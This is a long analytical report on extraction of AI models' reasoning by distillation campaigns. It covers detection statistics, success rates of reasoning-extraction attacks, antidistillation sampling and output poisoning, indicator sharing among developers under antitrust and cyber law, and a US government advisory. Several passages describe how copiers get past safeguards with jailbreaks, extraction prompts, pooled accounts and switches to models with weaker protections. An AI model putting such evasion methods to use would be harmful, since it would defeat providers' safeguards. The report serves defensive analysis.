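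It still makes sense to count reasoning, since OpenAI found that student models learned more from exact traces than from summaries. But the range is wide. If a campaign would have harvested 200 billion tokens of reasoning, a 90% cut leaves 20 billion, about as much text as Lambert's team used to fine-tune Olmo 3, while a 99% cut leaves 2 billion. A campaign might still be worth running for 20 billion tokens but not for 2 billion.

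The figure also leaves out extraction that Anthropic does not detect, and this matters more after a new defence than before it, because operators look for another way in. Here is an invented example, in billions of tokens a month:

| | Detected | Undetected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new defence | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| After | 1 | 35 | 36 |

The provider would measure a fall of 99% when the real fall was 70%, which would still be a success. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how far its figures are from the truth, and Anthropic can only estimate the error.

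Anthropic also reported a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) ties this rate to the classifiers, so it is presumably measured per request. In that case, an honest developer whose coding agent sends 500 requests a day could lose up to one every two days, and might have to pay for it. If the rate were per account, at most one honest customer in a thousand would be affected.

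A low false-positive rate can still produce many mistakes when honest traffic greatly outnumbers copying. Suppose a provider receives a billion honest requests and three million copying requests in a day. Its classifier catches 90% of the copying and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest requests. It would flag 2.7 million copying requests and one million honest ones, so about 27% of the requests it flags would be honest. The real share could be far lower, since Anthropic's rate is an upper limit and its traffic is not public.

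Anthropic described the safeguards as roughly as robust as those that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons, and said that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*). Anthropic's judgement of how hard the safeguards are to defeat is little evidence of how well they prevent copying, because a copier needs many thousands of successes and can tolerate a high failure rate.

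### What OpenAI's November figures measure

On 20 November, OpenAI reported how often its own attacks on its models had worked, rather than estimating how much copiers had taken. In its account of its defences, OpenAI treats this as a measure of resistance to extraction, separate from its work on detecting campaigns.

In OpenAI's in-house tests, the average success rate of attacks aimed at reasoning from earlier in a conversation fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9% in tests with six attacking models, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a news summary that the site labels as machine-written.

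Dividing one by the success rate gives the average number of attempts a copier needs for each success. The last two columns multiply this by 10,000, the number of examples in Jiang's experiment:

| Reasoning from | Success rate before | Success rate after | Attempts for 10,000 traces, before | Attempts for 10,000 traces, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the conversation | 54.0% | 0.2% | 18,500 | 5 million |
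| The current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 44,000 | 1.1 million |

A sensible copier would now target the current request, so 1.1 million attempts is the more relevant figure. Someone willing to pay for millions of exchanges could afford that many, but each failure gives OpenAI a chance to notice the account. If an account survived 50 attempts before a ban, the copier would need about 22,000 accounts.

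The averages could hide a weak spot. If five of the six attacking models never succeeded and the sixth succeeded 5.4% of the time, the average would also be 0.9%. A copier would then use the sixth model and would need 185,000 attempts instead of 1.1 million. Operators do search for such weak spots. Anthropic describes a company that sent more than 12,000 different trial requests, almost all of which failed, and then built a larger campaign on the few that had worked.

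The tests also do not include attacks that OpenAI has not thought of. OpenAI trains the model against known attacks, so similar ones should rarely succeed. GPT-6 Astra was released in September, after OpenAI had dealt with the July campaign, but it still revealed earlier reasoning in more than half of the tests. Either the July fix was narrow, or the tests left out some of the API's protections.

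OpenAI has also been banning thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over distillation, according to DoNews. This number measures effort, and it could rise because OpenAI is catching a larger share of copiers, because there are more of them, or because the same ones keep opening new accounts. The average number of useful traces copiers collect from an account before it is banned would be more informative, since it would show how many accounts they need to copy a model, but it would cover only the accounts OpenAI had found.

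### Altering the answers

Blocking a copier reveals that the provider has noticed. A provider could instead keep answering a suspected copier but make the answers less useful for training a model. Jiang's study, described earlier, groups the ways of doing this into perturbation, which changes the wording, poisoning, which adds errors, and throttling, which withholds information.

Of the three, only throttling did much to protect mathematical ability in Jiang's tests, which supports the companies' decision to hide or summarise reasoning. Throttling did not protect coding ability, which nearly every campaign in Anthropic's report targeted.

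The rewording in Jiang's tests was indiscriminate. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to choose the changes that do a student the most harm. The provider keeps a student model of its own as a stand-in for the copier's. It then makes a slightly damaged version of this student by moving the parameters a small step in the direction that most increases its errors on a test task. For each possible next token v, it calculates

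Δ(v) = [log p′(v) − log p(v)] / ε,

where p is the student's probability for the token, p′ is the damaged student's, and ε is the size of the step. If Δ is positive, the damaged student likes the token more than the healthy one does, and a student that learns to write it will move a little towards the damaged version. The teacher, whose own probability for the token is q(v), then picks its next token with probability proportional to

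q(v) × exp(λΔ(v)).

The provider sets λ, and a higher value harms the student more but makes the text less natural. Suppose the teacher would continue a sentence with "so" 60% of the time and "since" 40% of the time, and λΔ is −0.5 for "so" and +0.5 for "since". The new weights are 0.6 × 0.61 = 0.36 and 0.4 × 1.65 = 0.66, so "since" now appears about 64% of the time. Either word may be good English, but the harm comes from thousands of such choices that all push in the same direction.

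A talk on *Antidistillation Sampling* compared two students, each trained on samples from a teacher that solved 80% of its problems. The student trained on ordinary samples scored 62%, and the one trained on altered samples scored about 45%. Most of the altered text read well, but fragments of computer code appeared in a problem about schoolchildren's money. The speaker expected that copiers could get around the method, and filtering out the strangest passages would be an obvious first step.

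A provider can also build the alteration into the model by retraining only its last layer, which turns internal activations into token probabilities. The provider then doesn't need to run a second model alongside the first. This method again aims to keep answers correct and useful to a reader but make them misleading as training data for a student model.

All these methods are more troubling when the provider applies them only to suspects. A customer can complain about an error message but may never notice subtly worse text. If the detector was wrong, an honest company will have built its product on answers that its supplier deliberately made worse. Applying the changes to everyone removes that unfairness but makes the product slightly worse for all paying customers.

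### Sharing the dice between accounts

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* instead couples the randomness across accounts. A language model uses a random number to pick each token. Normally the provider draws new numbers for every request, so 100 accounts that send the same question get 100 different answers. Together, these answers show a student model the range of ways the teacher might respond.

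Suppose the teacher solves a problem by algebra 70% of the time and by drawing a diagram 30% of the time. If 100 accounts submit the problem and each gets separate random numbers, they would receive about 70 algebraic solutions and 30 diagrams. If the accounts all shared the same random numbers, they would receive 100 copies of one solution. A customer with one account would still have a 70% chance of getting algebra, so their service would be unchanged, and only someone who pools answers from several accounts would be worse off.

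Partial coupling can also do a lot. If n answers have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. For 100 answers with a correlation of 0.1, this is 100 / 10.9, or about nine.

The provider would not have to decide who is a copier, so a wrong decision could not harm anyone. But the benefit depends on accounts asking the same thing. A copier who sends 100,000 different maths problems once each would lose very little unless the coupling also covered similar questions. It would work especially poorly against Moonshot's and DeepSeek's relayed requests, which came from real people with their own problems.

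### Which attacker a test assumes

A defence that ruins one student may barely trouble another. Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, treat the problem as a contest between a teacher, whose answers must stay useful, and a student that adapts to whatever the teacher does. In symbols, the provider looks for

min over T, max over S, of performance(S, T),

where T is a way of answering that customers would still accept, S is a way of learning from the answers, and performance is how well the student does afterwards. The provider should judge each T by the best student that anyone could train against it.

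Most tests use a fixed student instead. Jiang's student, for example, gave equal weight to all 10,000 answers, including the wrong ones. A more careful copier would look for the most valuable examples and give them more weight, as the adaptive student of Allouah and colleagues does. To defend against copying, their teacher suppresses the outputs that would help a student most. A test with a fixed student can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is.

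*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, a paper from researchers at ETH Zurich, makes the related argument that a defence's success depends on the attacker one assumes. The assumptions could include how many queries the copier can afford, whether they can recognise altered text, and what other training data they have. A defence that triples the cost of a copy would stop a student with a small grant but not Alibaba. One that spoils 30% of the answers would work better against a copier who cannot check them than against one who uses maths problems with known solutions and discards every wrong answer.

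Safeguards that protect one model may shift the copying to a competitor's model. When Zhipu wanted cyber skills for its GLM-5.3 model, it first tried Anthropic's Fable but gave up because the safeguards were spoiling the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. They took the solutions mainly from the other company's model and used Claude to grade them.

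## How competing developers exchange indicators, March 2025 to December 2026

When Anthropic's safeguards spoiled Zhipu's results, Zhipu's employees took most of their solutions from another American company's model instead. That company would have wanted to know which accounts, network addresses and prompts Anthropic had seen. Investigators call such signs of a campaign indicators, and one company can pass them to another. Six American companies have had an agreement to exchange indicators since March 2025, although its published terms do not mention distillation.

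### What the Frontier Model Forum agreement covers

On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to the most advanced AI. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum listed three categories of information in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The last column of this table suggests how distillation might fit each one:

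| Category | The Forum's examples | Possible use against distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions), poisoned training data | A prompt that exposes hidden reasoning |
| Threats, meaning unauthorised access to a model or manipulation of it | Likely attackers, their methods, cyber-threat indicators | Addresses and payment details behind fraudulent accounts |
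| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | Little, unless a copy acquires such an ability |

Only members could receive the information, and the Forum said it had narrowly limited the scope to risks to national security and public safety. Members do not have to share anything. The "threats" category fits an operator who opens 1,000 accounts under false names, because that operator has no authorised access. It fits less well when a company signs up under its own name, pays its bills and trains a rival model on the answers. That company has broken a contract, but it is harder to call its access unauthorised.

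The agreement also limits how recipients may use shared information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, lists nine permitted uses, such as planning for incidents, testing models and fixing one's own vulnerabilities. Members may also use the information to improve threat detection and build profiles of attackers, but "solely for safety and security purposes". A member could therefore use it to search its accounts for a copier, but not to win the sender's customers.

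The companies' safety argument therefore matters for more than public relations. The agreement can cover copying that is dangerous because the copy loses the original's safeguards, but it is much harder to see how it applies to copying that only costs the developer money.

For a long time, outsiders could not tell whether the members were sharing much. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside assessment of AI companies, said the details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear. The Forum reported in its *Progress Update* of February 2026 that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The update gave no numbers, and none of its examples concerned distillation.

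### The move to distillation in April 2026

The Forum published its paper *Adversarial Distillation* on 23 February 2026, the same day Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The paper describes methods of copying and warns that each has innocent uses. It contains no indicators and no procedure for exchanging them.

On 6 April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. According to a Claw Times summary of the story, OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

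Some later accounts made the arrangement sound more formal. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) wrote that the three firms had "announced plans" and would report Chinese copying publicly. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, had described an exchange already under way.

The arrangement is credible because OpenAI has confirmed it and Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It is still unknown how many indicators the companies exchange, how quickly they do so, and whether any company has caught a copier as a result.

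The Forum's public description of the agreement did not change after April. Its May paper kept the same three categories and did not mention distillation. But its executive director, Chris Meserole, treated distillation as a major security threat in his June testimony to a House subcommittee. In the written version, *The AI Security Landscape*, he also said that all six members were party to the agreement.

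The Forum does not seem to have gained any members since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its list of *Publications*, which runs to the end of July 2026, shows none. In February the Forum planned a trial of sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models, and in May it was still working on this.

xAI, the developer of Grok, is not among the Forum's six members. The US agencies' September advisory names Grok among the models that Chinese companies have copied. If the members shut out an operator, it could move to Grok, and xAI might receive no warning through the Forum.

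### One indicator, from detection to use

The Forum has not published an example of a shared indicator, so the following case is invented. Developer A finds 300 accounts that sent the same unusual prompt template between 2 and 9 March. Many of them connected through one network address. On 10 March, A sends the other members this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network address | 203.0.113.40 |
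| Active | 2 to 9 March |
| Prompt template | "Mark this [subject] solution against rubric [code], then write the ideal reasoning" |
| Payment | A coded version of one card number |
| Confidence | High for the template, low for the address, which may belong to a proxy service |
| Suggested use | Search past traffic, but do not block on the address alone |
| Expires | 24 March |
| Who may see it | Members' security teams |

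Developer A has removed names, email addresses, the model's answers and the text the accounts inserted into the template. It has also left out how much the accounts spent, which is commercial information, and how its classifier found them. A suspects a particular company but does not name it. Developer B can search its own records for the template but cannot check A's suspicion.

The card number needs more protection than a simple hash, which is easy to reverse. A hash is a code calculated from the number, and the same card always produces the same hash, so B can compare hashes without seeing A's customers' cards. In a 16-digit card number whose first six digits identify the bank, the last digit is calculated from the others, so only nine digits are unknown. An ordinary computer can try all one billion possibilities for a bank in minutes.

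Adding a secret key to the calculation keeps outsiders from doing this, but any member with the key could still do it. A neutral body such as the Forum could instead hold the key and notify two members only when their cards match.

B searches its records for 2 to 9 March and finds 60 accounts that used the address. Only nine of them sent the template. One of the nine paid with the card A had reported, which connects the activity at the two companies. B also finds that all nine accounts were opened within the same hour, which A could not have known. B can start from these nine and look for accounts that take turns with them, as Khilar's expansion method does.

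The remaining 51 accounts belonged to other customers of the same proxy service, who were using them to translate letters, write essays and fix code. If B had blocked the address, 85% of the accounts it cut off would have had no known connection to the copying.

### How an indicator goes wrong

Network addresses go stale quickly because operators rent them and give them up. If operators abandoned a tenth of their addresses every day, only 23% (0.9¹⁴) would still be theirs after two weeks. If a language school rented 203.0.113.40 on 12 March and B searched current traffic instead of traffic from the dates in A's record, B would find the school's students. An expiry date prevents some of these mistakes, but only if the recipient's software acts on it.

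A prompt template usually stays useful for longer, although an operator can reword it in minutes and may do so in response to A's ban. A could warn B first and ban the accounts a few days later, which would help B but allow more copying at A.

Reports can also appear to confirm each other when they do not. Suppose B replies only that it has seen the address too. This adds almost nothing, because B looked for the address after reading A's report, and any customer of the proxy could have produced the match. But a third developer who receives both messages may think that two companies have independently found the same copier. The accounts' shared opening hour, however, is new evidence. B should therefore say which facts it found itself and which it took from A.

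### What clouds and resellers can see

Even two cooperating developers may miss most of a campaign. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese operators deliberately spread their requests over several providers so that none of them sees the whole operation. When a provider blocks one route, the operators' software automatically switches to another. Each company along the way holds different information:

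| Company | What it can see | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer selling through its own API | Prompts, answers, account and payment details | A reseller's customers, and requests to other developers' models |
| Cloud company selling the developer's model | Its customer's identity, bills and use of other cloud services | The same customer's accounts with the developer |
| Aggregator offering many developers' models | One customer's requests to several models | Requests the customer sends by other routes |
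| Unauthorised proxy service | Its customers' payments and requests | What those customers buy elsewhere |

A developer may know little about customers who buy access to its model through a cloud company. On some services the cloud company runs the model and does not pass customers' prompts to the developer, as Amazon has done with Bedrock. The cloud company then has to detect any copying. It may also have evidence that the developer could not get from its own API. For example, it might be renting the customer the chips used to train the student model.

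If a customer uses an aggregator to send the same 50,000 mathematics problems to Claude, GPT and Gemini, each developer sees one large batch of mathematics, but the aggregator can see that all three models received the same problems. The customer might be comparing models to copy, or only choosing which one to buy, so the pattern does not prove copying. A proxy service that sells access without permission may hold the most useful records, but its business depends on hiding its customers.

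Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run large cloud businesses and belong to the Forum, so the agreement could in principle cover those businesses, but it is unclear how far it does in practice. The Forum's May paper lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the participant in the sharing trial and does not state whether Google's cloud business also receives the information. No independent aggregator belongs to the Forum.

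### Cases in which companies helped each other

In one early case, Microsoft discovered the transfers through OpenAI developer accounts that it linked to DeepSeek. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and its cloud provider, so the case is weak evidence of whether rivals would help each other.

Anthropic provided a better example in February 2026, when it said that other companies had seen some of the same operators behave in the same way on their own platforms. It did not name the companies or say which of its three accusations their evidence supported. That evidence is stronger if the companies noticed the activity before Anthropic told them what to look for. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists "intelligence partners" among the sources that help it detect misuse, so it apparently receives information as well as sharing it.

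After the July 2026 campaign, OpenAI warned other developers about the technique that had exposed its models' hidden reasoning. The warning described a vulnerability rather than listing suspicious accounts, and it would fit the first category of the Forum's agreement. Such warnings accuse no one, contain no customer data, and stay useful after the operator has changed every address and payment card. A developer can test its own model against the technique the day it receives the warning.

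None of these cases shows a developer using another developer's indicator to discover a campaign it had missed. Companies may have good reasons not to publish such a case, because operators could learn from it which of their traces were visible. But without at least one example, or a count of them, it is impossible to say how much the exchange adds to what each company finds alone.

### Antitrust law

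US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information is not illegal in itself, but courts consider what the competitors exchanged and what it allowed them to do. Sharing pricing plans is legally risky because it helps competitors keep prices high. Agreeing not to serve a particular rival is also risky, and courts rule some boycotts of this kind illegal without weighing the reasons for them.

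Companies worried that sharing cyber-threat information with competitors could break antitrust law long before AI developers did. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a joint policy statement to reassure them. The agencies said that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because technical details such as the IP address behind an attack reveal little about prices or business plans. An IP address or a prompt template from a copying campaign seems to reveal just as little.

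The comparison is imperfect because hackers who attack a bank are not usually its competitors, whereas Moonshot and Alibaba sell models that compete with those of the Forum's members. Cutting off the two companies' accounts protects the members' models but also weakens their competitors. The members would argue that their rivals have no right to fraudulent accounts, and they would probably be right. That argument would be weaker against an American start-up that had used its real name.

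Meserole asked Congress in June for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. He added in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable". So two months after Bloomberg's report, the organisation running the exchange still considered the law uncertain.

The companies can considerably reduce their antitrust risk by sharing evidence and deciding separately how to act on it. One company can tell another that certain accounts sent a particular template, and the other can check this. An agreement among them to stop serving a company would be much closer to a boycott, even if it rested on the same evidence. The Forum says it built its legal and technical arrangements to ensure antitrust compliance, but it has not published the rules members follow when they discuss a suspect.

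### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows private companies to exchange cyber-threat indicators with each other and with the government. It exempts these exchanges from antitrust law and protects companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules. Before sending an indicator, a company must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

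Whether the Act covers distillation depends on its definition of a cybersecurity threat. The definition requires an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or the information in it. It excludes conduct that only violates a consumer's terms of service. A plain reading gives different results for different kinds of evidence:

| What a developer wants to share | Does the Act protect it? |
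|---|---|
| Stolen login details that resellers use | Almost certainly, because someone is using a system without authority |
| A prompt that exposes hidden reasoning | Probably, because it defeats a safeguard that keeps information confidential |
| Addresses behind fake accounts that collect ordinary answers | Unclear, because the accounts are deceptive but the model only gave answers it was meant to give |
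| The name of an honest customer who trained a competing model | Probably not, because this is mainly a breach of contract |
| A list of customers and what they spend | No. The Act specifically says that it does not permit exchanges of customer lists |

The third row matters most because it describes much of the traffic in Anthropic's disclosures. A developer could argue that false identities make the whole effort unauthorised and that the model's capabilities are confidential information. A defendant would reply that the developer sells the model's answers to anyone with a valid account. Both arguments are reasonable, so companies have good reason to want guidance before relying on the Act.

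They also cannot be sure how long the Act will last. It first expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. A stopgap measure keeps the liability protections in force until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035. They are trying to get a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

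Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). That demand, which has little to do with AI, is the obstacle in the Senate.

If the Act lapses again, exchanging indicators will not become illegal. Companies will stay protected for what they shared while it was in force, but for anything new they will have to rely on ordinary antitrust law and the 2014 statement. Cautious lawyers may still tell them to wait, and an indicator such as a prompt template could become much less useful in the meantime.

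### Commercial secrets

An indicator can reveal information about the company that shares it. A list of templates shows which of a model's skills copiers value most, and the number of accounts using them gives a hint about sales. A working extraction prompt is even riskier to share, because the rival who receives it could use it. This worry is plausible, since Musk's evidence about xAI showed that American developers do distil each other's models.

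The Forum's restrictions on use offer some protection, but a member would find it hard to prove that a rival had broken them. Sending less is more dependable. A developer can fix its own model before describing the weakness to others, and can send a template without saying how many accounts used it.

Secrecy also encourages free riding. Each member benefits from the indicators it receives, but sending them takes staff time and reveals information to rivals. A voluntary agreement cannot stop a member from receiving indicators while sending few, though with only six members, the others would notice.

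The Frontier Model Forum warns that exchanges can overwhelm their members with reports that lack context or clear relevance. If developer A sent developer B every address it had banned, B's investigators might spend their time on old proxy addresses and miss the template that could have led them to a campaign.

### Shared lists and smaller rivals

The companies that exchange indicators also sell many of the strongest models and forbid customers from using them to build competitors. A list of suspected copiers will therefore include some of their potential competitors, perhaps including small American companies. Urwin (2026), in *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*, suggests that such alliances could let a few companies increase their competitive advantage "at the expense of everyone else".

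This would matter even more if American start-ups took up distillation openly. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) reports that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, told CNBC that he "would do nothing" about Chinese distillation and that there might be a case for "an American distillation regime". A start-up that distilled models without permission could send the same prompts as a Chinese campaign. The providers might have a legitimate contractual complaint against it, but that is a poor reason to put it on a list meant for threats to national security.

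Sharing also makes a start-up banned by mistake more likely to lose access to other developers' models. If three developers each wrongly banned one honest start-up in 100, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one honest start-up in a million would lose access to all three. If two of the developers copied the first one's bans, one in 100 would lose access to all three.

Small developers also have trouble joining the exchange. The Forum's *Membership* criteria require a firm to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. This keeps the group small enough for its members to trust each other, but it excludes companies that might need warnings or want to challenge an accusation. The Forum has promised to extend sharing to other frontier developers, but this would help a company like xAI more than a small start-up.

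The best protection would be for each developer to check an indicator against its own records before acting on it, as B did in the invented case. Companies could also exchange only evidence of deception, such as stolen cards and extraction prompts, and leave out customers who compete with them but have not deceived them. The Forum has published nothing that shows whether its members do either.

### How banks exchange threat information

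Other industries have exchanged threat information for decades through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. Banks and other financial companies founded theirs, the FS-ISAC, in 1999. It differs from the Forum's arrangement in several ways:

| | FS-ISAC | Frontier Model Forum agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Thousands of financial firms, including small banks | Six large technology and AI companies |
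| Cost and entry | Fees that rise with a firm's size | Proof that a firm can develop or deploy frontier models at scale |
| Who may see a report | The sender chooses a colour label | Members only, with no published system of labels |
| Anonymous reports | Allowed | No published rule |
| Main subject | Attacks on firms and their customers | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities of frontier AI |

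The labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams in many industries use. Recipients must keep red information to themselves, but they may share amber information with others in their organisation who need it, green information with the wider community, and clear information with anyone. The US agencies marked their September advisory on distillation as clear. A developer could label a working extraction prompt red and a general description of the technique green, so that smaller companies would still get a warning.

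Anonymity is less useful in the Forum than among banks. A small bank can report an attack to thousands of others without revealing that it was the victim. In a group of six companies, a report about a prompt that exposes Claude's reasoning must come from Anthropic or one of the clouds that sell Claude.

The FS-ISAC was most clearly useful in 2012 and 2013, when Iranian hackers flooded the websites of dozens of American banks with traffic. The first banks attacked shared technical details, which gave later targets a chance to adjust their filters. It is difficult to say how much damage this prevented, because there was no comparable group of banks without access to the exchange. Banks could tell at once whether a warning was correct, because a flood of traffic is easy to recognise. An AI developer that receives a prompt template has a harder task, because hundreds of innocent customers may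 be using something similar.

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act legally protects banks that share information about named customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism. Before sharing, a bank must register with the Treasury and check that the other bank has registered. Banks may use the information only for purposes listed in the rules, such as deciding whether to keep an account open. AI developers have no equivalent protection for sharing information about suspected copying, so a developer that sends a rival a suspect's name takes a larger legal risk than one that sends only the template.

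## What governments contribute and what they ask for, 2026

Developers had been complaining to Washington about distillation since early 2025, and in April 2026 the White House began to act on their complaints. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent memorandum NSTM-4 to federal departments on 23 April. In it he accused foreign organisations, mostly in China, of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to copy American models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026).

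The administration promised to share information about distillation attacks, help companies coordinate against them, help develop best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold those responsible to account. The security newsletter Risky Business wrote that these promises looked much like the steps that had failed to stop 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. That criticism is fair for the last promise, which does not commit the administration to penalising anyone. Sharing information could be more useful, because an intelligence agency can learn things about a Chinese company that a developer's API records don't show.

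Kratsios said the copiers could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026), but could release models that appeared to match them at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

The State Department then told its diplomats by cable to raise the matter with their host governments. It also sent Beijing a démarche, a formal diplomatic protest. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports that the cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic had accused the same three companies in February, so the names alone don't show that the government had discovered anything for itself.

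In June, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum directing the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* notes that the memorandum also directed them to protect American models from Chinese distillation.

### Kratsios accuses Moonshot

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). According to Quartz (2026), he added that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models and had acquired restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand.

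Anthropic could not have learned about servers in Thailand from Claude's traffic alone. That detail suggests the government had another source, such as intercepted messages, an informant or a supplier's records. But the accusation was made in a post on X that did not set out the evidence, so outsiders had to take it on trust. Moonshot had not responded when Park (2026) reported the accusation in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*.

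Anthropic's September report partly supports Kratsios, but it describes Moonshot as mainly relaying its own customers' requests to Claude. That differs from running an internal distillation platform, though Moonshot could have done both. The two accounts may also share a source. If Anthropic briefed the White House before 22 July, its later report adds detail to the accusation but does not independently confirm it.

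The administration defended legitimate distillation in the same week, with Kratsios saying that it "plays a vital role" in open AI development, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). American start-ups depend on open models, many of which are Chinese or were trained on other models' outputs, so opposing all distillation would have hurt them too.

### Six companies in the September advisory

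The NSA, CISA and FBI published their joint advisory on 8 September. They said that six Chinese companies had taken billions of tokens from American models, in millions of requests, since at least late 2024:

| Company | Period | American models the agencies list | What the company wanted, according to the agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Legal work, writing, question answering and agents, for R1 and V3 |
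| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 entries from the same four families | Software engineering, mathematics and reinforcement learning, for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, and creating images and characters |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini | Reasoning and software engineering, for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nine versions of Claude and GPT-5 | Coding and agents, for Step 4 |
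| Z.AI (Zhipu) | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies wrote that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55% to 80%, so if the agencies followed that convention, they had considerable doubt. Government awareness also does not mean that the government ordered it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as tacitly encouraged by Beijing, which goes further than the agencies' phrase. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction.

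### Access routes and usage signals

A Chinese company can reach the same American model through the developer's API, a cloud provider, an aggregator or a "transfer station", the Chinese name for an unauthorised proxy service. It can also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among its engineers. The agencies say the companies run central software that chooses a route for each request. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) says the choice depends on availability and quotas, and SecureWorld adds price. StepFun spread its sessions across a pool of employees' accounts so that no account reached its limit.

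Transfer stations mostly serve people who aren't distilling models. The newsletter ChinaTalk describes an open market on Taobao, GitHub and Telegram where ordinary Chinese developers can use Claude for as little as 10% of the official price. It argues that American accounts wrongly describe the proxies as something AI companies set up for distillation. If ChinaTalk is right, a provider that finds a transfer station learns that someone is breaking its regional rules, but very little about whether anyone is training a model.

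Flat-fee subscriptions are one way resellers can sell access so cheaply. If a $200 subscription allows use that would cost $2,000 through the API, a reseller that uses all of it every month pays 10% of the API price. The agencies therefore tell developers to compare each subscription's fee with its use. The reseller in this example uses $2,000 worth, whereas a person who writes a few programs a week might use less than $200 worth.

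The agencies also tell developers to watch for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum and for throughput on the scale of a whole enterprise. An honest customer usually tries a model before depending on it, so its use grows over days or weeks, but a reseller that has just replaced a banned account already has customers waiting. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) lists further signs from the advisory, including one account that connects from many addresses and client programs, and use that continues around the clock without the breaks a person would take.

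These signals are well suited to detecting pooled subscriptions and would probably have flagged Alibaba's heavily used accounts. They would have missed OpenAI's July campaign and the Moonshot relay, whose accounts sent only a few requests a day. They also seem to be getting less reliable every month as more honest customers leave coding agents running overnight.

### The three recommendations

The agencies ask developers to do three things:

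1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, and limit the damage.
2. Subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers.
3. Share intelligence with other developers, cloud platforms and aggregators, so that someone can see a campaign that spans all of them.

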